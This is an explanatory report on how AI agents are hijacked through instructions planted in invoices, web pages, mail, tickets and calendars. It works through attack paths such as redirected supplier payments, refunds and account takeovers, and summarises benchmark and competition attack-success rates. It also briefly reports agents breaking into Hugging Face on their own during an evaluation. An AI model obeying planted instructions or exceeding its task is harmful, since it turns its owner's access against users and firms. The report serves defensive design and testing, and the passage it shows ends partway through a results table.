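# Agent hijacking in enterprise and financial systems

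## What agent hijacking is and why it reaches connected systems

Agent hijacking is an attack in which someone writes instructions into material an AI agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out using the access its owner gave it. An AI agent is a program that does work for someone by running a language model in a loop and carrying out the actions the model selects, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database, changing code or entering a payment.

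*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection in which the agent takes "unintended, harmful actions". Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will process while doing someone else's task. If a planted sentence makes an email assistant write a slanted summary, that is an injection, but the assistant is hijacked only when it sends, deletes or pays something its user did not ask for. The distinction matters when reading the evidence, because most reports from the open web count planted sentences and very few document actions.

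### One request, followed through

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to enter the March invoice from the firm's paper supplier. The software around the model first assembles one long text from the developer's general instructions, a description of each tool, any notes it saved from earlier sessions (the agent's memory) and the clerk's request. It then passes this text to the model.

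The model returns more text, including a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its fields in a fixed format. For example, the call might name a mailbox search tool and specify a sender and the current month. No request reaches the mail server until the surrounding software parses this text, attaches a credential such as a password or access token, and sends the request.

The server checks the credential and returns the message with the invoice. The software adds the invoice to the text and runs the model again. The model then produces a call to the accounting tool to create an entry with the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. The software sends this call to the ledger under a service account, which belongs to a program and often has the same permissions whichever employee is using the program. The ledger checks that the account may create entries, then creates the entry. The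 mailbox and the ledger are connected systems, meaning the agent can read or change them through its tools.

An attacker can add a paragraph to the invoice in white text on a white page, so that the clerk won't notice it. In it, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks and instructs whatever software is processing the document to update the account number on file. Everything happens as before until the second run of the model, when the input contains requests from both the clerk and the attacker. The model may produce tool calls for both. If it does, the surrounding software handles the extra call like any other and attaches the same credential. The ledger then checks whether the service account is allowed to edit supplier records. If the firm lets its agent maintain those records, the check passes and the next payment to the supplier goes to the attacker.

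The ledger received a well-formed request from an account with permission to make it, so nobody had to break into anything. Nothing the ledger received showed that the request originated in a paragraph of an invoice rather than with the clerk, the one fact that would have exposed the fraud. The ledger checks the agent's standing authority, which is everything its credentials permit. It has no record of the agent's task authority, the much smaller set of actions needed to enter one invoice.

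### Why planted text can work as an instruction

The model contributes to this failure because of how developers supply its input. CAISI explains that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with other data in a "unified input". The model therefore receives the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the invoice as one sequence.

Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and a careless program runs it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the engine can never treat the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models cannot be fixed this way. A database engine processes commands and data differently, whereas a model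 only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can put markers around untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the owner or user could have written, and can train the model to give it less weight. Both measures help, but the model still has no built-in separation between commands and data.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental results that fit this account. Thirteen models were asked to summarise web pages that contained planted instructions. The models followed those instructions in 3.9 per cent of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when they received a snapshot that preserved its structure. Information about where a sentence sat on the page therefore reduced compliance but did not eliminate it. In six runs, the model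 pointed out the malicious instruction and complied with it anyway. Recognising an attack does not by itself prevent a model from making the attacker's tool call next.

Success rates vary widely with the model and the attacker's effort, and the fact that agents can be hijacked does not mean that most attacks work. For buyers, the important dispute is whether better models will eventually eliminate the problem. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. Gavish (2026), who works at a company that sells such agents, largely agrees in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describing the problem as one that needs continuing work. Gavish adds that an attack may need no user input, which would be the case for an assistant that processes mail as it arrives.

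### The confused deputy

The ledger's part in the failure is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output. One user named the billing file as the destination, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the bills.

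A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that uses them for someone who lacks them. In Hardy's example, a user had no right to access a file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's right. Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever had started it, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file. An agent that reads a stranger's invoice while holding write access to the ledger is in the same position as the compiler.

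Hardy's colleagues first added a way for the compiler to declare which authority it was invoking. That worked for files, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output in the billing file would then have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

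Hardy's remedy carries over to agents only in part. In a compiler, a programmer can find each line that opens a file and attach the right authority to it. A model has no such line, because the same next-token prediction that produces the rest of its output also determines whose request it serves. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends putting the safeguards outside it. Designers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call, work out the worst result, and constrain the tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. If the remaining risk is still too great, the task may be a poor use for a language model. Constraining the tools this way follows Hardy's principle, because the connected system can require a narrower right than the agent's full permissions, however confused the model is.

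### What hijacking is not

Other failures cause similar damage but need different fixes. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. A familiar example is jailbreaking, where users try to get a model to ignore its maker's restrictions. The user of a hijacked agent is the victim, and may only have asked for a summary. The wording of the two attacks can overlap. Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43 per cent of the instructions they collected from the web.

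Hijacking also differs from theft of the agent's password. A thief signs in as the agent, perhaps from an unfamiliar machine, and the owner can end the intrusion by changing the password. A hijacker never has the password. The requests come from the agent's own server as usual, and changing the password doesn't remove a planted paragraph that is still in the mailbox or has been saved to the agent's memory.

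An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (Maxwell, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the agents acted autonomously. Narrow permissions also help against this kind of failure, but a filter that looks for hostile text in incoming documents does not.

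### From demonstration to the open web

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, when the usual worry was that users would attack the application they were using. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, in which the attacker's instructions are placed in text the model retrieves. They showed that hidden text on a web page could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the chatbot open beside the page, and they also demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools. Their central claim was that a model processing retrieved text is much like a computer running a stranger's program. They foresaw instructions that copy themselves into an agent's memory and outlast the session, and emails that make an assistant send the same instructions to other people. Many of their scenarios still needed the chatbot to persuade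 a person to do something, such as give up a password. As developers connected models to more tools, attacks no longer needed that step.

For three years the evidence came mostly from researchers testing whether they could attack systems. In spring 2026 several groups looked for real attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes the case of a scam page with hidden text meant to make automated advertising reviewers approve it.

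In April Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used a model to assess whether each passage seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI systems away. A few pages contained crude attempts to steal data, at least one of which looked like a site owner's experiment. Others contained attempts to make an agent delete its user's files, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Malicious detections rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the rise may be from a very low base.

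The security company Forcepoint published findings the same week that sound more alarming. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live sites. One carried complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another steered donations to a payment link, and a third contained a request for a secret access key. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique and that the repeated wording across sites suggests organised tooling. But the examples are mixed, and include one site with instructions to write a poem about corn and another with instructions to repeat the word "cows". The page with the key request also mentioned a "flag", the term hacking contests use for the secret players hunt for, so it may well have been a puzzle.

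Khodayari and colleagues give a sense of scale that both company reports lack. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Data from two internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. More than half tried to make a model produce garbage. Thousands more were meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to reveal automated visitors. Only 13 sought information, with nine aimed at the developer's hidden instructions and four at other secrets. Another 157 tried to trigger destructive commands. Some 54 templates covered 95 per cent of cases, and most of the text came from the sites' own operators. That suggests a more mundane explanation for Sewani's shared templates, which is that site owners copy one another.

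These figures are a minimum because the search relied on known phrases, mostly missed pages behind a login, and could not detect sites that show hostile text only to AI visitors.

Neither Google nor Forcepoint reported a completed theft or named a victim. Their methods could hardly have found one, since a web page doesn't record which agents read it or what they did next. Forcepoint later got a planted instruction to work, but Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* presents that as a laboratory demonstration against a single unguarded email summariser. The public evidence from these searches shows that people are trying to hijack agents, mostly clumsily, but not how often an attempt has led to a loss of money or data.

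*Notes from Underground*, published by Proofpoint, another security company, in July 2026, reports that criminals on closed forums advertise tools for planting instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and had not seen criminals use them regularly or at scale. It speculates that criminals have had little reason to switch while tricking people still works so well. Some of the tools may not work. One places its text in a part of the PDF that an agent might never process. The calendar tool looks more practical. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation entered the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, and an assistant asked to summarise the day's meetings would read the planted text. None of the searches of the public web covered emails, attachments or calendars, which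 office agents read all day.

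## Mapping what a hijacked agent could do

What a hijacked agent could do depends mostly on how its owner has set it up, so the owner can work this out even though the searches of the open web did not show how often attackers succeed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, recommends tracing the path from untrusted content to a consequential action, then finding the boundary that limits the effect. The five questions below follow that path in order.

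1. Who can write what the agent reads? The answer often includes strangers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test in which they put instructions in the description field of a €0.02 bank transfer. The bank's assistant read them when the customer asked about recent transactions.
2. Which tools can it call? The list should name functions, since a single connection to a ticket system may let the agent search tickets, edit them, write to outsiders and administer the system. An update can also add a write function to a connection that used to be read-only.
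3. Under whose identity does it act? With an employee's login, the agent inherits everything that employee may open. A service account often reaches further still.
4. What does each connected system check? The ledger in the invoice example checked only the account's permissions. Other systems check the amount, the recipient or whether a second person has agreed.
5. What happens automatically afterwards? A new address on a customer's record redirects the next parcel, and at some firms an accepted code change starts a software release.

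An incident at Instagram shows why the last two questions matter. At the end of May 2026, attackers took over accounts, including the Obama White House's, by asking Meta's AI support assistant to add an email address to someone else's account, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The attackers typed the request themselves, so this was not hijacking through planted text. This seemingly clerical change gave them control of the account because the new address could receive a password reset. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a texted code, regardless of what the assistant has agreed to do. According to Paganini's *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, the attackers reportedly acknowledged that accounts with this protection largely resisted the attack.

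### Standing authority, task authority and the excess

S is the set of actions within the agent's standing authority, and T is the subset within its task authority. The excess, S − T, contains every action the agent could take but currently has no reason to take, including most of those an attacker wants.

Accounts and scripts usually have far more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that build and publish code automatically), of which 99.8 per cent had more permission than they needed. These figures describe ordinary accounts and scripts, but companies give agents the same kinds of account. Agents also use more access than they need when no attacker is involved. In another study cited in the paper,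 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

A hijacking does harm in the excess only if the model requests an action outside T and the connected system carries it out. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured these two steps separately. For a request q, let C equal 1 if q is outside T and 0 otherwise. Harmful execution H equals 1 if q is outside T and the system executes it, and 0 otherwise. Narrower credentials can reduce H to 0 while C stays at 1.

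The experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models each read planted instructions and produced their next request. The test software submitted identical copies of that request under different credentials, so any difference in outcome came from the credentials rather than variation in the model's output. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. Of these, 1,649 went through under broad credentials and none went through under credentials limited to the task's actions and resources. The requests that went through made up 8.9 to 37.8 per cent of valid decisions, depending on the model.

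That zero is almost true by definition, because the same list of permitted actions determined both what counted as harmful and what the narrow credentials allowed. Hagverdiyev also wrote the list by hand for every scenario. In a real deployment, somebody has to derive that list from a request like "sort out this complaint", which may or may not authorise a refund. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, concedes that nobody can list every authorised call when people state tasks in ordinary language.

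The level of detail in T also matters. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, gave an agent only the functions that each task needed and ran it through part of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48 to 7 per cent, with one older model. Every attack that still worked used only functions the task required, and about half of them sent money to the attacker through the function the agent needed to pay a bill. That payment is within T if T lists only functions, but outside it if T also specifies the recipient. Enforcing such a limit requires a design that can tell a legitimate recipient from a planted one.

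### Why access controls and logs miss the breach

Supercomputing centres strictly control who may use what, which makes them a good test of whether ordinary security would detect an agent that leaves T while staying within S. In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, Li (2026) considers an agent that a researcher has asked to find out why a computing job failed in project A. The agent has to read the job's log, where an attacker has planted text. The researcher also belongs to project B. If the planted text leads the agent to open project B's files or launch an unrelated job, the agent has left its task without exceeding the researcher's permissions. Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent".

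Every control then works as designed, but none checks whether the researcher intended the agent's actions. The login system confirms the researcher's identity. File permissions allow the researcher to read project B, and the scheduler, which shares out computing time, charges the new job to an account that may run it. Barriers between users are irrelevant because everything happens inside one user's session. Software that monitors data leaving the site may find only an encrypted request to the company that runs the model, like those the agent sends all day.

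A full log of the agent's actions has the same gap, because it shows that the agent opened project B but not whether the researcher or the poisoned log prompted it. An investigator might notice a job at an odd hour but would have no record of the assignment to compare it with. Li concludes that the agent's software must record the task and link later actions to it, since nobody can reliably reconstruct T from access records afterwards. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) makes the related point that scheduler rules apply to the submitted job, not to the steps the agent took to reach it.

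Li's paper presents an argument without attack rates, and the benchmark that would supply them was still in development in July 2026. But the argument applies to any system that grants permissions to accounts rather than to individual tasks, including most company mailboxes and databases.

### Reach

S is not the limit of the damage, because one permitted action can make others possible. Reach, written R, includes those too. Start with R₀ = S. Then add everything that the actions in the set unlock, whether the agent or the attacker would carry it out, and repeat:

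Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ U(Rₖ)

U(Rₖ) is the set of systems and actions that become available once someone has used those already in Rₖ. R is the set reached when a round adds nothing new. R always contains S, and S always contains T.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes a simpler measure, the set of all resources an account can access in a graph of permissions. Such a graph might not have shown the risk of the Instagram takeovers, because the support assistant didn't need permission to log in as a customer. The password reset gave the attacker that ability.

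R is a worst case, since it assumes that every step succeeds. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) similarly warns that a positive result in its permissions analysis identifies a configuration to review but doesn't show that anyone has carried out an attack. But R can also be too small if the owner doesn't know about an automatic process. OpenAI's guide adds a useful stopping point, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. For instance, if a person must approve payments, an unapproved payment is outside that limit even though the agent can request it.

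### A customer-support agent, worked through

Suppose an online shop has an agent that works through its support queue. The agent reads tickets, searches customer records, sends email, changes contact details and issues refunds of up to $200.

Every message to the support address becomes a ticket that the agent reads, so anyone can send it text. The agent uses one service account for all five tools, so it can open any customer's record no matter which ticket it is handling. The mail server lets it send email to any address, and the customer database lets it change any customer's details. The refund system checks that the order exists, that it has had no earlier refund, and that the amount is no more than $200 or the price paid, whichever is lower. It then returns the money to the original card or, on request, emails a gift card to the address on file. The shop's website also sends password-reset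 links to the address on file, and a logged-in customer can order goods with a saved card.

Now a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived broken. T consists of reading that ticket, looking up that customer and order, refunding $60 to the card that paid for the lamp and sending the customer one reply. Every other customer's record, every other order and all changes to contact details are in S − T. (A customer who lies about the lamp gets a refund from within T. That is ordinary fraud, and narrower permissions won't prevent it.)

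The search for R starts with the contact-details tool. Once the agent has replaced a customer's email address with the attacker's, the website will send the attacker a password reset link, and the refund system will send the attacker that customer's gift cards. In the next round, the attacker controls the account and can see the customer's order history and use the saved card. The attacker can then use the order numbers to get more refunds and the card to buy goods for delivery to their own address. In this simple shop, a further round adds nothing.

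The table lists the combinations that lead to each kind of harm. Every combination includes reading tickets, because that is how the attacker's instructions reach the agent.

| Harm | Tools needed besides reading tickets | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Search records, send email | The agent emails customer records to the attacker in bulk |
| Disclosure | Change contact details | The attacker resets passwords and reads accounts one at a time |
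| Alteration | Change contact details | False email and postal addresses on customer records |
| Code execution | No combination | None |
| Payment | Issue refunds | The attacker gets refunds on their own orders and keeps the goods |
| Payment | Search records, issue refunds | The shop refunds orders that nobody complained about |
| Payment | Change contact details, issue refunds | Gift cards for other people's orders go to the attacker |
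| Payment | Change contact details | The attacker buys goods with customers' saved cards |
| Disruption | Send email | Mail providers block the shop's address after it sends phishing messages |
| Disruption | Change contact details | Customers lose access to their accounts |

The contact-details tool identifies customers by their current email address, so by itself it endangers only customers whose address the attacker knows. With the search tool, the agent can find the others. The $200 limit applies to each order, so it doesn't cap the total loss. If there are 500 eligible orders of $200 or more, those alone could cost the shop $100,000.

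Something similar to the phishing entry has happened in practice. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that a security researcher got customer-service chatbots to send phishing emails from companies' own addresses, though the researcher did this by typing to the chatbots directly.

The shop might remove the email tool first and have staff send the replies, since email is the obvious way for data to leave. Or it might remove the contact-details tool and let customers edit their details on the website. Here is the table again for each choice.

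| Harm | Without the email tool | Without the contact-details tool |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Accounts, one at a time, through password resets | Customer records in bulk, by email |
| Alteration | False addresses on customer records | None |
| Code execution | None | None |
| Payment | All four routes remain | Refunds on the attacker's own orders, and unrequested refunds to other customers |
| Disruption | Customers lose access to their accounts | Mail providers block the shop's address |

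Removing email slows disclosure but leaves every payment route open. Removing the contact-details tool ends account takeovers made through it and closes two of the four payment routes, probably with little disruption to the support desk. The agent can still email the whole customer list to a stranger, however. To prevent that, the shop could limit searches to the records of the ticket's sender, provided it can verify who the sender is. Letting the agent email only the person who opened the ticket would not help, because the attacker opened it.

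Restricting a tool in a real product can also leave the agent another way to do the same harm. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and analyses which of them coding agents could bring about under different settings. OpenCode's Plan setting restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves it the command line, which can also change files. It allowed the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build setting. Gemini CLI's Plan setting, which removes the command line, allowed 76 outcomes, compared with 552 under that program's default. An owner who removes a tool should therefore check whether the agent can still cause the harm another way.

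### Two screening rules

Working out R for every agent takes time, but two short rules can identify dangerous designs sooner. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In an attack, the untrusted content supplies the instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and external communication sends it out. External communication is easy to overlook, since an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click.

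The support agent has all three properties, so the rule correctly identifies it as dangerous. Without the email tool, the agent seems to pass, but an attacker can still collect refunds and take over accounts. The rule was meant to cover only data theft, not refunds. In an account takeover, private data does leave, although the agent itself sends nothing out. The agent changes the address on an account, and the website then sends a reset link to the new address. Someone who checks only the agent's list of tools would miss this route.

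Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, such as through human approval. Meta borrowed the form from a 2019 rule for Chromium browser programmers. That rule, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

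The support agent breaks Meta's rule even without the email tool, because issuing refunds and updating contact details also change state. Its job is to answer the public, so the shop can't restrict it to trusted senders, and it needs access to orders to settle complaints about them. The shop can therefore comply only by having staff approve each email, change and refund. Meta acknowledges that people may approve such requests blindly.

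Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs together with the ability to change state. An agent with that pair can do harm even without access to private data. For example, the support agent without its search tool can still redirect a named customer's account or refund the attacker's orders.

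Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive access property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property may change things freely, but only in systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as an isolated test environment. On this reading, the support agent without its search tool still has all three properties, because the refund system and the customer database are both sensitive. Meta also changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

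The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on a judgement about which systems are sensitive. For example, a tool that only adds labels to tickets can give away stock if the warehouse automatically ships a replacement for every ticket labelled "lost parcel". Before counting properties, an owner therefore has to know what happens automatically after an action, which is at least part of the work of finding R. The count also doesn't measure the size of the loss, since it is the same for a $5 refund limit as for a $50,000 one. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving an account only the permissions its task needs.

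Counting by session can also miss an instruction that the agent saves to its memory. The instruction can return in a later session, when the agent reads nothing from outside and appears to comply with the rule. Checking each agent separately can leave a similar gap. In an accounts-payable team that Alhindi analysed, all five agents kept the rule individually, but text from a supplier's email could still reach the agent that makes payments.

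## Testing how often an agent can be hijacked

Researchers measure how often hijacking works by attacking agents in simulated workplaces. In each test, they give the agent a legitimate task, plant an instruction where the agent will read it, and check whether the agent completed the attacker's task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did. For a single model, this rate can range from zero to about 80 per cent, depending on the task, the attacks and the number of tries.

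### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. The bank has 11 tools, 16 customer tasks and 9 attacker tasks. For example, the customer asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. AgentDojo pairs every customer task with every attacker task in the same environment, which gives 16 × 9 = 144 cases for the bank and 629 across all four environments.

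To run a case, the software puts the attack text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a file, and starts the agent on the customer's task. Ordinary code then checks the bank's records. The attack succeeded if the money went to the attacker's account, regardless of what the agent told the customer. A second check tests whether the agent did what the customer asked. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

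An agent that does nothing can't be hijacked, so AgentDojo also reports how many customer tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker task as a direct request from the user. If the agent fails the task even then, failing it during an attack isn't evidence that the agent resisted the attack.

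In the first results, the more capable models of 2024 were easier to attack. Weaker models looked more secure partly because they often accepted the attacker's instruction but then failed to complete the task. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, but these attacks were generic, with much the same wording for every model.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tests agents by using a language model to work out why hijacking attempts fail and to generate new ones. AgentDyn, a test described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't score well by ignoring all of them.

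### What happened when the attackers adapted

In January 2025, CAISI showed how much testing with generic attacks can understate the risk. It tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, then developed new attacks against this model on some of the workspace tasks. On tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

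Both tests used the same model, so the whole increase came from the attackers' effort. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and Slack environments, which the team had not designed them for. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

CAISI also looked at five attacker tasks separately. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but rates varied widely between tasks. Attackers often succeeded in getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which could give them control of the user's computer. Theft of the files succeeded less often but would do far more harm than the email to a stranger.

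When CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on a later attempt.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

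1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.57, the formula gives an 81.5 per cent probability of at least one success in two attempts. After 25 attempts, the probability that all have failed is 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion. CAISI's figure of 80 per cent is far lower than the formula predicts.

One reason is that success rates differ between tasks, and the formula doesn't work on an average. Suppose that three of five tasks succeed 90 per cent of the time, one succeeds 15 per cent of the time and one never succeeds. (These are invented figures, not CAISI's.) The average is 57 per cent. After 25 independent attempts at each task, the first three are almost certain to have succeeded at least once, the fourth has a 98 per cent chance and the fifth still has no chance, so the new average is just under 80 per cent.

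Attempts at the same task are also correlated. CAISI repeated the same attacks, so the attempts differed little except for randomness in the model's output. If a particular wording reliably fails against a model, repeating it 25 times will not help. But a real attacker can change the wording after a failure, so the success rate could exceed 80 per cent.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which the vendor Superalign reproduces, show the same pattern over more attempts. Attacks on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth. With Anthropic's extra safeguards on, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. The two 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have used very few scenarios.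 In a constrained coding test, 200 attempts against the same model all failed, so the rate for one kind of work is little help in predicting the rate for another.

### The 2026 competition

A public competition lets many people attack the same models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

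The competition had 41 scenarios, each with one harmful behaviour as the target. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The published rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

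Participants also had to keep the attack hidden from the user. In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. The agent's log might still show the attack, but few users read logs. Requiring concealment makes the test more realistic in one respect, because a user who notices a strange payment right away may be able to stop it.

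The requirement also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its final reply also passed the test in about 53 per cent of those, giving the published 8.5 per cent. The 16 per cent is the more relevant figure for an owner who worries about the payment itself, hidden or not. For Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, the comparable figures were between 1 and 3 per cent.

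The denominator matters just as much. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Both figures are correct, but anyone comparing two tests needs to know which denominator each test used.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) stresses that successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. This growth may overstate how many different weaknesses people found, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. An attack reused with one word changed counted again. A better measure of breadth is the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, which was 13 of 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

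Anthropic, whose model did best, proposed the competition and commented on its design. However, participants saw the models under random aliases, which would have made it hard to favor one company's models.

#### Attacks that worked on more than one model

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

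An attacker who can beat a strong model can therefore often beat weaker ones with the same text, without practising on them. The evidence for the strongest model is thin because it comes from only 44 attacks. Attacks also sometimes failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, which is another reason to repeat each attempt.

Switching models after an incident may therefore not help an owner. A weaker model, perhaps chosen to save money, could leave the agent open to the same attack and to cruder ones.

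#### Capability and resistance

The competition provides little evidence that more capable models are automatically safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate for each model with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against models with better scores. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Even if it is real, differences in capability would account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success.

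Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded less often against the larger ones, at 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5, 1.0 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends using such comparisons when choosing a model.

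### What developers publish about newer models

Several generations of models have appeared since the competition, and their developers publish hijacking rates in system cards, which describe how a company tested a model. The OpenAI figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The agency Digital Applied (2026) took the Anthropic coding figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. The last row comes from a commissioned test that Heaton (2026) describes in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*.

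| Model or product | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, August 2026 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same tests | 3.32% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same tests | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, October 2026 | 2.87% | Cross |
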